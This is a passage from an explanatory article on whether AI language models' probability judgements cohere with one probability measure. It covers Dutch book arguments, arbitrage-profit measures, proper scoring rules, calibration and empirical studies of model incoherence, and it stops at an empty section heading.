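# Whether AI systems' probability judgements are coherent with a single probability measure

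## What it means for probability judgements to fit one measure

An AI system's probability judgements fit one measure if they could all have come from a single probability measure. Probability theory limits how the probabilities of different events may relate to one another. For example, a language model (a program trained to continue text) that gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow should give 0.3 to no rain. Anyone can check this without knowing whether it rains, so the same check works for events whose outcome nobody will ever learn.

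### States, events and measures

A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Each of these is a *state*, a full description of the outcome as far as the question requires. An *event* is a set of states. "The home side does not lose" is the event that contains the home win and the draw. Three states make eight events, counting the impossible event, which contains no state, and the certain event, which contains all three. A *partition* is a list of events of which exactly one must occur. The three results form a partition, and so do "home win" and "no home win".

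A *probability measure* assigns a number to every event. It obeys three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives in the form due to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov:

- $P(A) \ge 0$ for every event $A$;
- $P(\Omega) = 1$, where $\Omega$ is the certain event;
- $P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ cannot both occur.

The probabilities of the three possible results of a match determine the probability of any combination of them. If a home win has probability 0.5, a draw 0.3 and an away win 0.2, then "the home side does not lose" must have probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

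Now suppose a system gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Each number is a valid probability, but they add up to 1.1. A set of judgements is *coherent* if a single probability measure could have produced all of it. This set is incoherent, because under the third rule the sum must equal the probability of the certain event, which is 1. The sum alone is not enough to identify which of the three numbers is wrong.

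Any two of those three numbers are coherent on their own. For example, 0.5 for the home win and 0.3 for the away win leave 0.2 for the draw. So a finding of coherence applies only to the questions the tester asked. Asking more questions can reveal a conflict but can never remove one, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that their measure of incoherence has this property. A system can also be incoherent without its probabilities adding up to the wrong total. If it gives 0.5 to a home win and 0.4 to "the home side does not lose", it has rated an event as more probable than a larger event that contains it.

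### A pipeline that depends on the wording

Software increasingly acts on such numbers without a person checking them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a program that sorts customers' messages. The program asks a model how likely it is that the customer wants a refund, and forwards the message to billing if the answer is above a set threshold. It also asks how likely it is that the customer does not want a refund, and sends the message to first-line support if that answer is above the threshold. The model answers the two questions separately, and nothing forces the two probabilities to sum to 1. If the model answers 0.60 to the first question and 0.59 to the second, and the threshold is 0.5, the program sends the message to both billing and support. If the programmer had included only one of the questions, the message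 would go to billing or to support depending on whether that question was phrased positively or negatively.

A sum of 1.19 is a real case. The company TypeSafe sells a model called Jev that returns probabilities instead of text. Its documentation, Kato reports, at one time showed a question and its negation with probabilities that summed to 1.19, and advised users not to hold the model to arithmetic identities between separate questions. (A later revision removed the example.)

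Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. They used 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked Jev for the probability that each label applied and, separately, that it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities. The sums differed from one by only 0.064 on average, but in 31 pairs both probabilities were above one half, and in one pair both were below. A program with its threshold at one half would therefore have given contradictory answers on about one pair in fifteen.

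### Coherence and accuracy

A forecaster who is certain of an away win assigns probabilities of 0, 0 and 1 to a home win, a draw and an away win. These numbers form a probability measure, so the forecast is coherent even if the home side wins and the forecast proves as wrong as it could be. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and no check on logical relations will ever find fault with that forecast.

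*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) illustrates the same distinction between inaccuracy and incoherence with the weather. Estimating a 10% chance of rain in London in December is badly misleading, but the mistake is about London's climate. Judging rain and snow together to be more likely than rain is a mistake in any climate. At least one probability in an incoherent set must be wrong, but coherence does not guarantee that any probability in a set is right.

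To measure accuracy one needs outcomes and a rule for scoring forecasts against them. Write $q$ for the probability the forecaster reports, and let $o$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

$$\text{quadratic: } S = 1-(q-o)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic: } S = o\ln q + (1-o)\ln(1-q).$$

The squared error $(q-o)^2$, averaged over forecasts, is the *Brier score*, and there a low figure is good. For a partition into several outcomes, the quadratic rule adds up the squared errors on all of them, and the logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability on the outcome that occurred. (In that second form the logarithmic rule presupposes coherent reports, since someone who put 1 on every outcome would always get the top score.)

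Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports its actual probability. Suppose that probability is 0.7. The expected squared error of a report $q$ is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21,$$

and this is smallest at $q = 0.7$. The expected logarithmic score, $0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$, also peaks at 0.7. Plenty of natural-looking rules fail this condition. If the penalty is the plain distance between $q$ and $o$, its expected value is $0.7 - 0.4q$, and the forecaster does best to report 1. The two proper rules differ most in how they treat misplaced certainty. The squared error on a single event never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score of someone who gave 0 to an event that then occurred is minus infinity.

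Among current models, the more accurate ones also seem to be more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on stocks. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, where a constant answer of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Their measure of incoherence, the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting at the model's own probabilities, differed by a factor of about a hundred between the best model and the worst. The rankings by accuracy and by coherence agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy results deserve some caution, because several models' training data may have extended past the dates they were forecasting.

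### Coherence and calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over many cases. Among all the cases where a calibrated system answers 0.7, the event occurs in 70%. Developers report calibration far more often than coherence, but calibration does not guarantee coherence.

Kato gives a small counterexample, adapted here to the weather, in which perfectly calibrated answers do not fit one measure. It rains on half of all days. Asked each morning "will it rain?", a system answers 1 on the days when it will rain and 0 on the others. Asked "will it stay dry?", it answers 0.5 every day. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, the second because half of all days are dry. But the two answers sum to 1.5 on every wet day and 0.5 on every dry day, so they never fit one measure, which would require them to sum to 1.

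A system can also be coherent but miscalibrated. Suppose it gives every match in a league a probability of 0.5 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for an away win. These probabilities sum to 1, so they are coherent for each match, but they are miscalibrated if the home side wins only three matches in ten over the season.

Calibration does guarantee coherence on average. If the answers to each question match frequencies, then the average answers are frequencies, and the frequencies of logically related events always fit one measure. A conflict between averages therefore proves miscalibration, without anyone checking outcomes. Li and colleagues found such a conflict in Jev's answers. Exactly one of their three labels applied to each text, so the average probability of "the label is X" had to be one third, but Jev's average was 0.380. When the researchers instead asked Jev to divide its probability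 among the three labels in one question, the answers summed to one automatically, so a calibration report on that form of question would have missed the excess.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, add two criticisms of calibration as a standard. First, a system that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer it gives is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't tell the user which answers to trust. It would also assign 0.7 to each of two incompatible answers. Second, calibration depends on the set of questions. If the set includes only questions the system got wrong, the same answers are badly miscalibrated. Coherence doesn't depend on the set in this way, because two answers that contradict each other still do so whatever other questions are included.

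Coherence alone is easy to achieve. Li and colleagues point out that a system that answered one third to every "is it X?" and two thirds to every "is it not X?" would pass all their checks without having read the text.

### Reading a probability off a model

All of this takes for granted that a model has a probability to report. There are several ways to extract one, and they disagree. (Economists call any such procedure *elicitation*.)

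A *verbalised probability* is one that the model writes out as part of its answer. A *token probability* is one that the model computes before it writes each piece of text, or token, when it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. One can therefore ask a yes/no question and read off the probability that the next token is "yes". Li and colleagues measured both kinds with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For the token version, they took the hundred most likely next tokens, added up the probabilities of those that amounted to "yes" and those that amounted to "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. They tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to one. The sum was off by 0.293 on average for token probabilities and by 0.122 for verbalised ones. The errors also tended to go in opposite directions. The token probabilities put both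 the statement and its negation below one half in 196 pairs, while the verbalised ones more often put both above.

Another method is sampling, in which the tester puts one question to the model many times, groups the replies by meaning, and treats the share of replies in each group as the model's probability for that answer. Matta and colleagues, who drew 16 replies per question, stress that this method assumes the spread of the replies matches uncertainty about the world. The spread comes from the random way the model picks its words, so the two may differ.

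The elicitation method also determines which checks can fail. Shares of replies sum to 1 by construction, so they cannot fail a check on their total. When Matta and colleagues instead had a model state its confidence in each of its different answers to a factual question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model reported near-certainty in many incompatible answers. Near-certainty can also hide faults, since a check that one probability equals the product of two others passes trivially when all three are close to 1. A failed check is therefore evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the elicitation method misreports them, or both.

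Whether the model sees its other answers matters as much as the method. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a *separate session*, a fresh conversation with no record of earlier ones, because that is how users ask questions in deployment. When they put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the incoherence of the open model GPT-OSS-120B nearly disappeared. But when Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request, its negation errors were unchanged at 0.064.

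The other is randomness. Most models draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get an answer of 0.70 once and 0.66 the next time. This variation alone may explain why a pair of answers sums to 1.03 instead of 1. The *noise floor* is the size of violation that such variation would cause by itself, and it can be estimated by repeating questions. For Jev it was 0.013, about a fifth of the violation that Li and colleagues measured.

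Repeating a question in the same words can miss instability that appears when the wording changes, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked some questions in three wordings. Two of the seven models tested, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had equally large average gaps between their direct answers and what their other answers implied. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings. Only persistent gaps are good evidence that the underlying judgements conflict.

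### Numbers, choices and their agreement

A system can reveal its probabilities without stating any. For example, its choice between £10 if the home side wins and £10 if the match is drawn suggests which result it treats as more likely. A test can examine stated numbers, choices between bets, or whether the two agree, and each has its own standard.

The standard depends on whether it applies to the probabilities a system states, its choices between bets, or both. Stated probabilities are *coherent* if one measure could have produced them all. Choices between bets meet the standard of *probabilistic sophistication* if the system ranks bets by the probabilities that one measure gives to their prizes, even if it does not maximise expected utility. Stated probabilities and choices together meet the standard of *subjective expected utility* if the system chooses as if it maximised expected utility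 under one measure, and that measure also fits the probabilities it states.

A system's stated probabilities and its choices can each meet their own standard of coherence without fitting the same probability measure. Suppose a system gives probabilities of 0.5 to a home win, 0.3 to a draw and 0.2 to an away win, but prefers a bet that pays £10 on a draw to one that pays £10 on a home win. The stated probabilities are coherent, and the choice fits any measure that makes a draw more likely than a home win. But no single measure fits both, unless £10 is worth more to the system after a draw than after a home win. Andrews (2026) makes the general point in *Revealed Rationality* that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences but fail to integrate them.

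Each of these tests assumes that a batch of answers comes from a single decision-maker. That is a safe assumption for a person, but a language model can answer as a weather forecaster in one conversation and as a gambler in the next, and it is not clear that the two should agree. Andrews proposes fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for coherence only within that role.

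## The Dutch book theorem and the profit an opponent can guarantee

An opponent can be certain of winning money from a system that gives 0.5 to a home win, 0.3 to a draw and 0.3 to an away win. Suppose the system treats each probability as the price in pounds of a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs, and will buy or sell tickets at that price. The opponent sells it one ticket on each result and collects £1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the opponent pays out £1 and keeps £0.10. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each at the system's stated prices, that loses the system money whatever happens.

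### De Finetti's theorem

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, identified degrees of belief with the prices of bets and called prices "coherent" if they allow no such book. His theorem for a finite list of events follows.

*Let a system state probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$. No Dutch book exists against these probabilities if and only if some probability measure $P$ has $P(E_i)=p_i$ for every $i$.*

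An opponent cannot guarantee a profit against coherent probabilities. Let $b_i$ be the opponent's stake on $E_i$, negative if the opponent sells. The opponent pays $b_ip_i$ and receives $b_i$ if the event occurs. The average receipt, weighted by the measure $P$, is $b_iP(E_i)$, which equals the price because $p_i = P(E_i)$. Each bet therefore has an average profit of zero, and so does any combination of them. A combination that made a profit in every state would have a positive average, so no such combination exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half of the theorem to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

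The other half needs some geometry. For a home win and its negation, the truth values are (1, 0) if the home side wins and (0, 1) otherwise. Every coherent forecast is an average of these two pairs, weighted by the probabilities of the two states, so the coherent forecasts fill the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With more events and states, they fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is the list of truth values for a possible state.

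An incoherent forecast lies outside the solid. The opponent finds the nearest point of the solid and sets the stake on each event to the coherent probability at that point minus the stated one. These stakes make a profit in every state because a flat surface separates the forecast from all the corners of the solid. For the forecast (0.6, 0.6), the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5). Both differences are −0.1, so the opponent sells equal stakes on both events. At £1 each, the opponent receives £1.20 and pays out £1.

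### The largest profit per unit staked

By doubling every stake an opponent doubles the profit, so the size of a Dutch book means nothing until someone limits the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar cap their total at one. Number the states $1$ to $m$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ occurs in state $j$ and 0 if it does not. The *arbitrage profit* is

$$\ell(p)=\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_{i=1}^n b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

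The sum is the opponent's profit in state $j$, the minimum gives the profit in the worst state, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing the stake. This is a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The opponent looks for the largest number $t$ such that the profit is at least $t$ in every state. Standard software finds the exact answer without information about which state occurs.

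In the football example, the stakes total £3 and the profit is £0.10, or 0.033 per unit staked. Lowering each of the three probabilities by the same 0.033 would make them sum to one. The arbitrage profit per unit staked always equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, if "distance" means the largest change to any single probability.

The proof takes three steps. An opponent who guarantees a profit in every state also guarantees it on average, whatever weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ the average puts on the states, and the least favourable average is simply the worst state. One can therefore replace the minimum over states with a minimum over probability distributions $\pi$. The next step is to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The minimax theorem permits this because the profit is linear in the stakes and linear in $\pi$, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets.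 Now fix $\pi$. It implies a coherent probability $(M\pi)_i$ for each event, and the opponent does best to put the whole stake on the event where this differs most from the stated probability. That leaves

$$\ell(p)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{i}\;\bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|.$$

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the same short proof and credits the result to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger. The result means that if the profit is 0.02, for example, changing each answer by at most 0.02 can make the whole set coherent, but a smaller limit would not be enough.

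Andrews and Sarkar work through an especially incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. The opponent buys the two narrow ranges and sells the wide one. With £1 on each, the profits are:

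| Return | Buy "−1 to 0" | Buy "0 to 1" | Sell "−1 to 1" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Elsewhere | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The stakes total £3, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0334/3, or 0.0111. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The first two sum to the third, apart from rounding.

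An arbitrage profit is the error in the sum divided by the number of bets needed to exploit it. The profit is therefore smaller than the error, which matters when comparing results. An excess of 0.19 on a question and its negation, like the one in Jev's documentation, takes two bets to exploit and gives a profit of 0.095. The same excess on a partition into three would give 0.063.

The program also finds conflicts that don't involve adding probabilities. Suppose a system gives 0.5 to a home win but 0.4 to "the home side does not lose", which includes a home win. The opponent sells the system a bet on the home win for £0.50 and buys a bet on the home side not losing for £0.40. The opponent keeps £0.10 if either side wins and £1.10 if the match is drawn.

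The program is quick to solve when the list of states is manageable, but if the statements have complicated logical connections, the number of states can double with each statement added. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether such a set is coherent is *NP-complete*, so no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as the set grows. He therefore also considers opponents who may combine only a few logically related statements at a time. Their profits are feasible to compute, but a system can be safe from all of them and still lose to an opponent who combines more. If a system gives the three results of a match probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1, an opponent who can bet on only two of them cannot guarantee a profit. Checks on single identities, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, have the same limitation.

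### Beaten in every state

Incoherence makes a forecaster less accurate than they could be, even if nobody bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Whichever occurs, the squared errors sum to $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would give $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$, so they are certain to have the lower squared error before anybody knows the outcome.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every state. For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every state. Both results hold when the penalties for all the events are added up using any proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that the penalty never jumps as the forecast changes.

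The reason is easiest to see with squared errors. The total penalty in a state is then the squared distance from the forecast to the solid's corner for that state. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner. In the example, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.02, which equals the difference between the penalties of 0.52 and 0.50. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure of difference derived from the rule, and the same argument holds. The guarantee for coherent forecasts follows from propriety. A coherent forecast has the lowest expected penalty under its own measure, so any rival must do worse in at least one state.

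The gain can be much larger in some states than in others. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a larger event that contains it. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both, which lowers the total squared error by 0.08 if both events occur or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the larger one occurs. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the theorem with this guaranteed minimum gain, which they propose as a measure of incoherence.

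The minimum gain from repairing incoherent forecasts depends on the scoring rule, so different rules can rank the same faults differently. For example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its negation sum to 1.1, as do forecasts of 0.95 and 0.15. Both pairs give an arbitrage profit of 0.05, and both have the same minimum gain under squared error. Under the logarithmic rule, however, the minimum gain is nearly three times as large for the second pair, because that rule penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

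Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that later proofs of the theorem, by Nielsen and by himself, dropped the requirement that the score be a sum over events but still assumed continuity. He then finds the weakest condition under which the theorem holds, and constructs a proper scoring rule for two outcomes that violates this condition. Higher scores are better under this rule, and the score jumps at the point where the second outcome becomes more likely than the first. Every coherent forecast scores at least 1.7 under one outcome and at most 0.71 under the other. The rule can give an incoherent forecast 1.2 under both outcomes and still be proper, and no coherent forecast then beats it under both. The usual quadratic and logarithmic rules are continuous, so the theorem applies to them.

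The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast does better than an incoherent one, not that all of them do. If the event occurs, the forecast of 0.6 and 0.6 does far better than a coherent forecast of 0.1 and 0.9, whose squared errors sum to 1.62.

### Is a sure loss a fault?

De Finetti's theorem is about prices. Philosophers have used it to argue that anyone's degrees of belief *ought* to be coherent, and this *Dutch book argument* needs three further premises:

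- A probability is a fair price in both directions, so someone who gives an event probability $q$ should be willing to buy or to sell a £1 ticket on it for £$q$.
- Bets that are fair one at a time are also fair together.
- It is a defect of rationality to be open to a sure loss.

Critics have attacked all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists ordinary reasons for refusing a bet at one's own odds, such as anxiety about a large stake or, for a small one, what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Buying a bet also differs from selling one, because the seller has the money from the start and may have to pay only later. Someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, can reasonably be 50% confident in it while knowing that £0.50 is not a fair price for the bet.

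Brian Hedden objects that the premise that a person's price for a bet equals her probability assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to a home win and 0.6 to no home win, and values a £1 ticket by weighting each outcome with her probability for it. At a price of $x$, a ticket on the home win gains $1-x$ with weight 0.6 and loses $x$ with weight 0.6. The total, $0.6-1.2x$, is zero at a price of £0.50. She would also pay £0.50 for the opposite ticket, and these two prices allow no Dutch book. Her price would equal her probability only if her two probabilities already summed to one. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, suggests a reply on which she may also pay the £0.60 that matches her probability. She would then be permitted, but not required, to make the bets that guarantee her a loss.

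A cautious system might instead quote a range of prices for each event, buying only at the bottom of the range and selling only at the top. Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's theorem that such ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when some probability measure fits inside all of them. For example, ranges of 0.45 to 0.50 for a home win and 0.25 to 0.30 for each of the other two results avoid a sure loss, because 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 fit inside them and sum to one. A system can therefore use a wide range to express ignorance without being incoherent.

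The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to the premise about combining bets. A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would accept either of two $2 bets alone, but not both, because he might lose both and have to walk home. The standard reply is to measure the payoffs in utility instead of money, but this works only if the utilities of separate bets can be added together. The philosopher David Christensen instead restricted his argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. His critics answer that any fault this reveals lies in the combination of the agents' beliefs and preferences, and that the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences.

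An incoherent person can avoid the sure loss by refusing to bet, or may never meet a clever opponent. She may even profit. If the opponent buys both tickets from her at £0.60 instead of selling them, she gains £0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a *Czech book*, and Alan Hájek pointed out that it seems to give an equally good argument for being incoherent. He fixes this by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at £0.60 and get the sure gain, but only an incoherent person is exposed to the sure loss.

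Many defenders of the argument think these objections take the betting story too literally. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, treats the Dutch book as a dramatisation of "divided-mind inconsistency", the fault of valuing the same thing in two different ways. Suppose someone gives probability 0.5 to a home win, 0.3 to a draw and 0.9 to "the home side does not lose". £1 tickets on the first two events together pay exactly what a £1 ticket on the third pays, yet she values the pair at £0.80 and the single ticket at £0.90. An opponent could profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher, but the inconsistency exists whether or not anyone trades. Armendt adds that it may be a minor flaw and that other considerations can outweigh it.

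This reply works well for violations of additivity, which make up most of the incoherence that testers find in language models. But someone whose only fault is to assign probability 0.9 to a logical truth has not obviously given the same thing two different values. The reply also assumes that two tickets held together are worth the sum of their separate values, which the man with the bus fare would dispute. Armendt's critics can therefore accept the theorem and deny that incoherence is always irrational.

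A language model can give the same claim two different probabilities just because the question is put in two formats. Dragonevskiy measured this in small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Within a single format, their answers were close to coherent. Bets that set one format against another, or a claim against its negation, guaranteed an opponent a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. He argues that training to imitate text can produce such gaps. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A perfect imitator will give the claim a higher probability when the prompt resembles the first author's writing. This is reasonable for predicting text, because style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of question format is not evidence about the claim.

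Measuring arbitrage profit requires far fewer assumptions than the Dutch book argument. The opponent is a hypothetical one in the linear program and the model never places a bet, so risk aversion, small stakes and refusals to trade are irrelevant. The profit shows how far the stated probabilities are from fitting a single probability measure. Whether a large profit is a fault in the model depends on what its users do with the probabilities.

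### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the program to forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the model saw the previous 60 daily returns with their dates, but not the company's name. It then gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations make four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session. The whole study used 365,100 answers.

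They mostly used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released just before the sample period and the most coherent of the 15 they tested. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain profits of this size, since the model answered to four decimal places and rounding could contribute at most 0.00005.

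At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199. Making its answers to a typical set of 14 questions coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 0.2. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. The accuracy theorem helps explain this contrast. The guaranteed gain in squared error depends on the *square* of the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so a profit of 0.2 on 14 events by itself guarantees an improvement of only about 0.003 in the Brier score. The close agreement between the two rankings must therefore have some further cause, perhaps that more capable models do better at both tasks.

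The comparison between models is limited because GPT-OSS-120B answered every question five times, while the other 14 models answered each question only once. For those 14, it is unclear from the results whether conflicts are persistent or due to random variation between answers. Random variation can raise the measured profit but cannot make it negative.

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was stable across repeated answers. The model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Averaging the five answers before running the program, which mathematically can never raise the profit, lowered it only modestly.

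Adding questions that link several outcomes raised the profit an opponent could guarantee. In one experiment, the model saw two stocks at once and answered the 14 questions about each, plus 16 about combinations, such as both returns falling in the lowest range. The combination questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic experiment. Linking questions also raised the profit in another experiment, where the questions covered up to four days ahead. Each longer set of questions contained all the shorter ones and added events that spanned several days, such as the stock rising on both of the first two days. Only sets with the same number of days can be compared directly, because the prompt also mentioned how far ahead the model should look, and that wording changed the answers even to questions about the first day.

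Part of the increase might come from the number of questions alone, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size, each with four events about single returns and four about combinations. In the linked sets, the combinations included all the parts of one single-return event, so the probabilities of those parts had to add up to the probability of that event. In the other sets, the combinations were spread across different events and no such sum applied. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

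Putting all 14 related questions in one query had the opposite effect, and the profit an opponent could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its negation also helped, but pairing events with weaker logical connections made the answers less coherent. The model can evidently produce coherent probabilities for these events when they all appear in the same query.

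Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit. Instructing it to count those frequencies itself, use them as starting estimates and then apply judgement raised the profit sharply, as did giving it a news headline about the company. Giving it only the company's name raised the profit less.

Most of the irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompt also made the answers less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. In one note the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note in which the user felt optimistic and one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even if the optimistic user knew something about the stock, that information should change related probabilities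 together. If a model moved its answers towards 70% for both an event and its negation, the two probabilities would no longer sum to 1, but the experiment doesn't establish that this happened.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, for which no outcomes exist yet. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, several times the next-day figure. They caution that all their forecasts concern stock returns, so other subjects might give different results. The experiments on wording and grouping used only GPT-OSS-120B, and the ranking of the 15 models might change if the questions were asked differently.

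## Checks on negations, conjunctions and other logical relations

Most researchers who test language models for coherence use small checks, each comparing a few answers that probability theory links, rather than running a linear program over a whole set of answers. A small check needs no list of states, and a failure shows which answers conflict. However, small checks can miss conflicts that are spread over many answers.

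### The identities in use

The table lists the checks, except those on conditional probabilities, that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* or that Li and colleagues use.

| Check | Condition | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | Equal and opposite errors in the two answers |
| Paraphrase | $P(A)=P(A')$, where $A'$ is $A$ in other words | Errors common to both wordings |
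| Partition | $P(A_1)+\dots+P(A_k)=1$ | Errors that cancel in the sum |
| Disjunction | $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)$ | Errors that cancel, such as a pull of all four answers towards one value |
| Conjunction bounds | $\max(0,P(A)+P(B)-1)\le P(A\text{ and }B)\le\min(P(A),P(B))$ | Errors that stay inside the range |
| Disjunction bounds | $\max(P(A),P(B))\le P(A\text{ or }B)\le\min(1,P(A)+P(B))$ | Errors that stay inside the range |
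| Monotonicity | $P(A)\le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | Errors in the permitted direction |
| Format agreement | The yes/no probability of "the label is X" equals the probability of X in a multiple-choice question | Errors common to both formats |

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to wind. These add up to 1.3, and no probability can exceed 1, so rain and wind must overlap by at least 0.3. The probability of "rain and wind" also cannot exceed 0.6, the probability of wind. Any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 is therefore coherent with the other two. If the system answers 0.4, the disjunction rule fixes the probability of "rain or wind" at 0.9.

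When two events are mutually exclusive, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies this rule to a fixed hierarchy of labels, in which a broad category's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of the narrower labels inside it. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) applies it to models that choose among options after seeing an image, by merging some of the options and asking again. Untuned models of every size gave the merged option a lower probability, on average, than the sum of the probabilities they had given its members.

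Format agreement matters because multiple-choice probabilities often sum to one automatically, as Jev's do, and so cannot fail the partition check. Comparing them with separate yes/no answers can still reveal an inconsistency.

A system with no information about the events can pass most of the checks in the table by answering 0.5 to every question. These answers pass the negation, paraphrase and monotonicity checks and fall within both sets of bounds. They also satisfy the disjunction rule, because 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5. They fail on a partition into three, where they sum to 1.5 instead of 1. They also fail if the tester splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A", which are mutually exclusive. The probabilities of those two should sum to the probability of "A or B", but the answers sum to 1 instead of 0.5.

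A system can pass every check on one or two events and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three football clubs a probability of 0.5 of winning the league. For any two of the clubs, it gives a probability of 0 that both win and 1 that either wins. These probabilities are coherent for each pair. But only one club can win, so the three clubs' probabilities should sum to at most 1, and they sum to 1.5. Detecting this requires checking all three clubs together, which is why the linear program is the stronger test.

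### Turning a violation into a number

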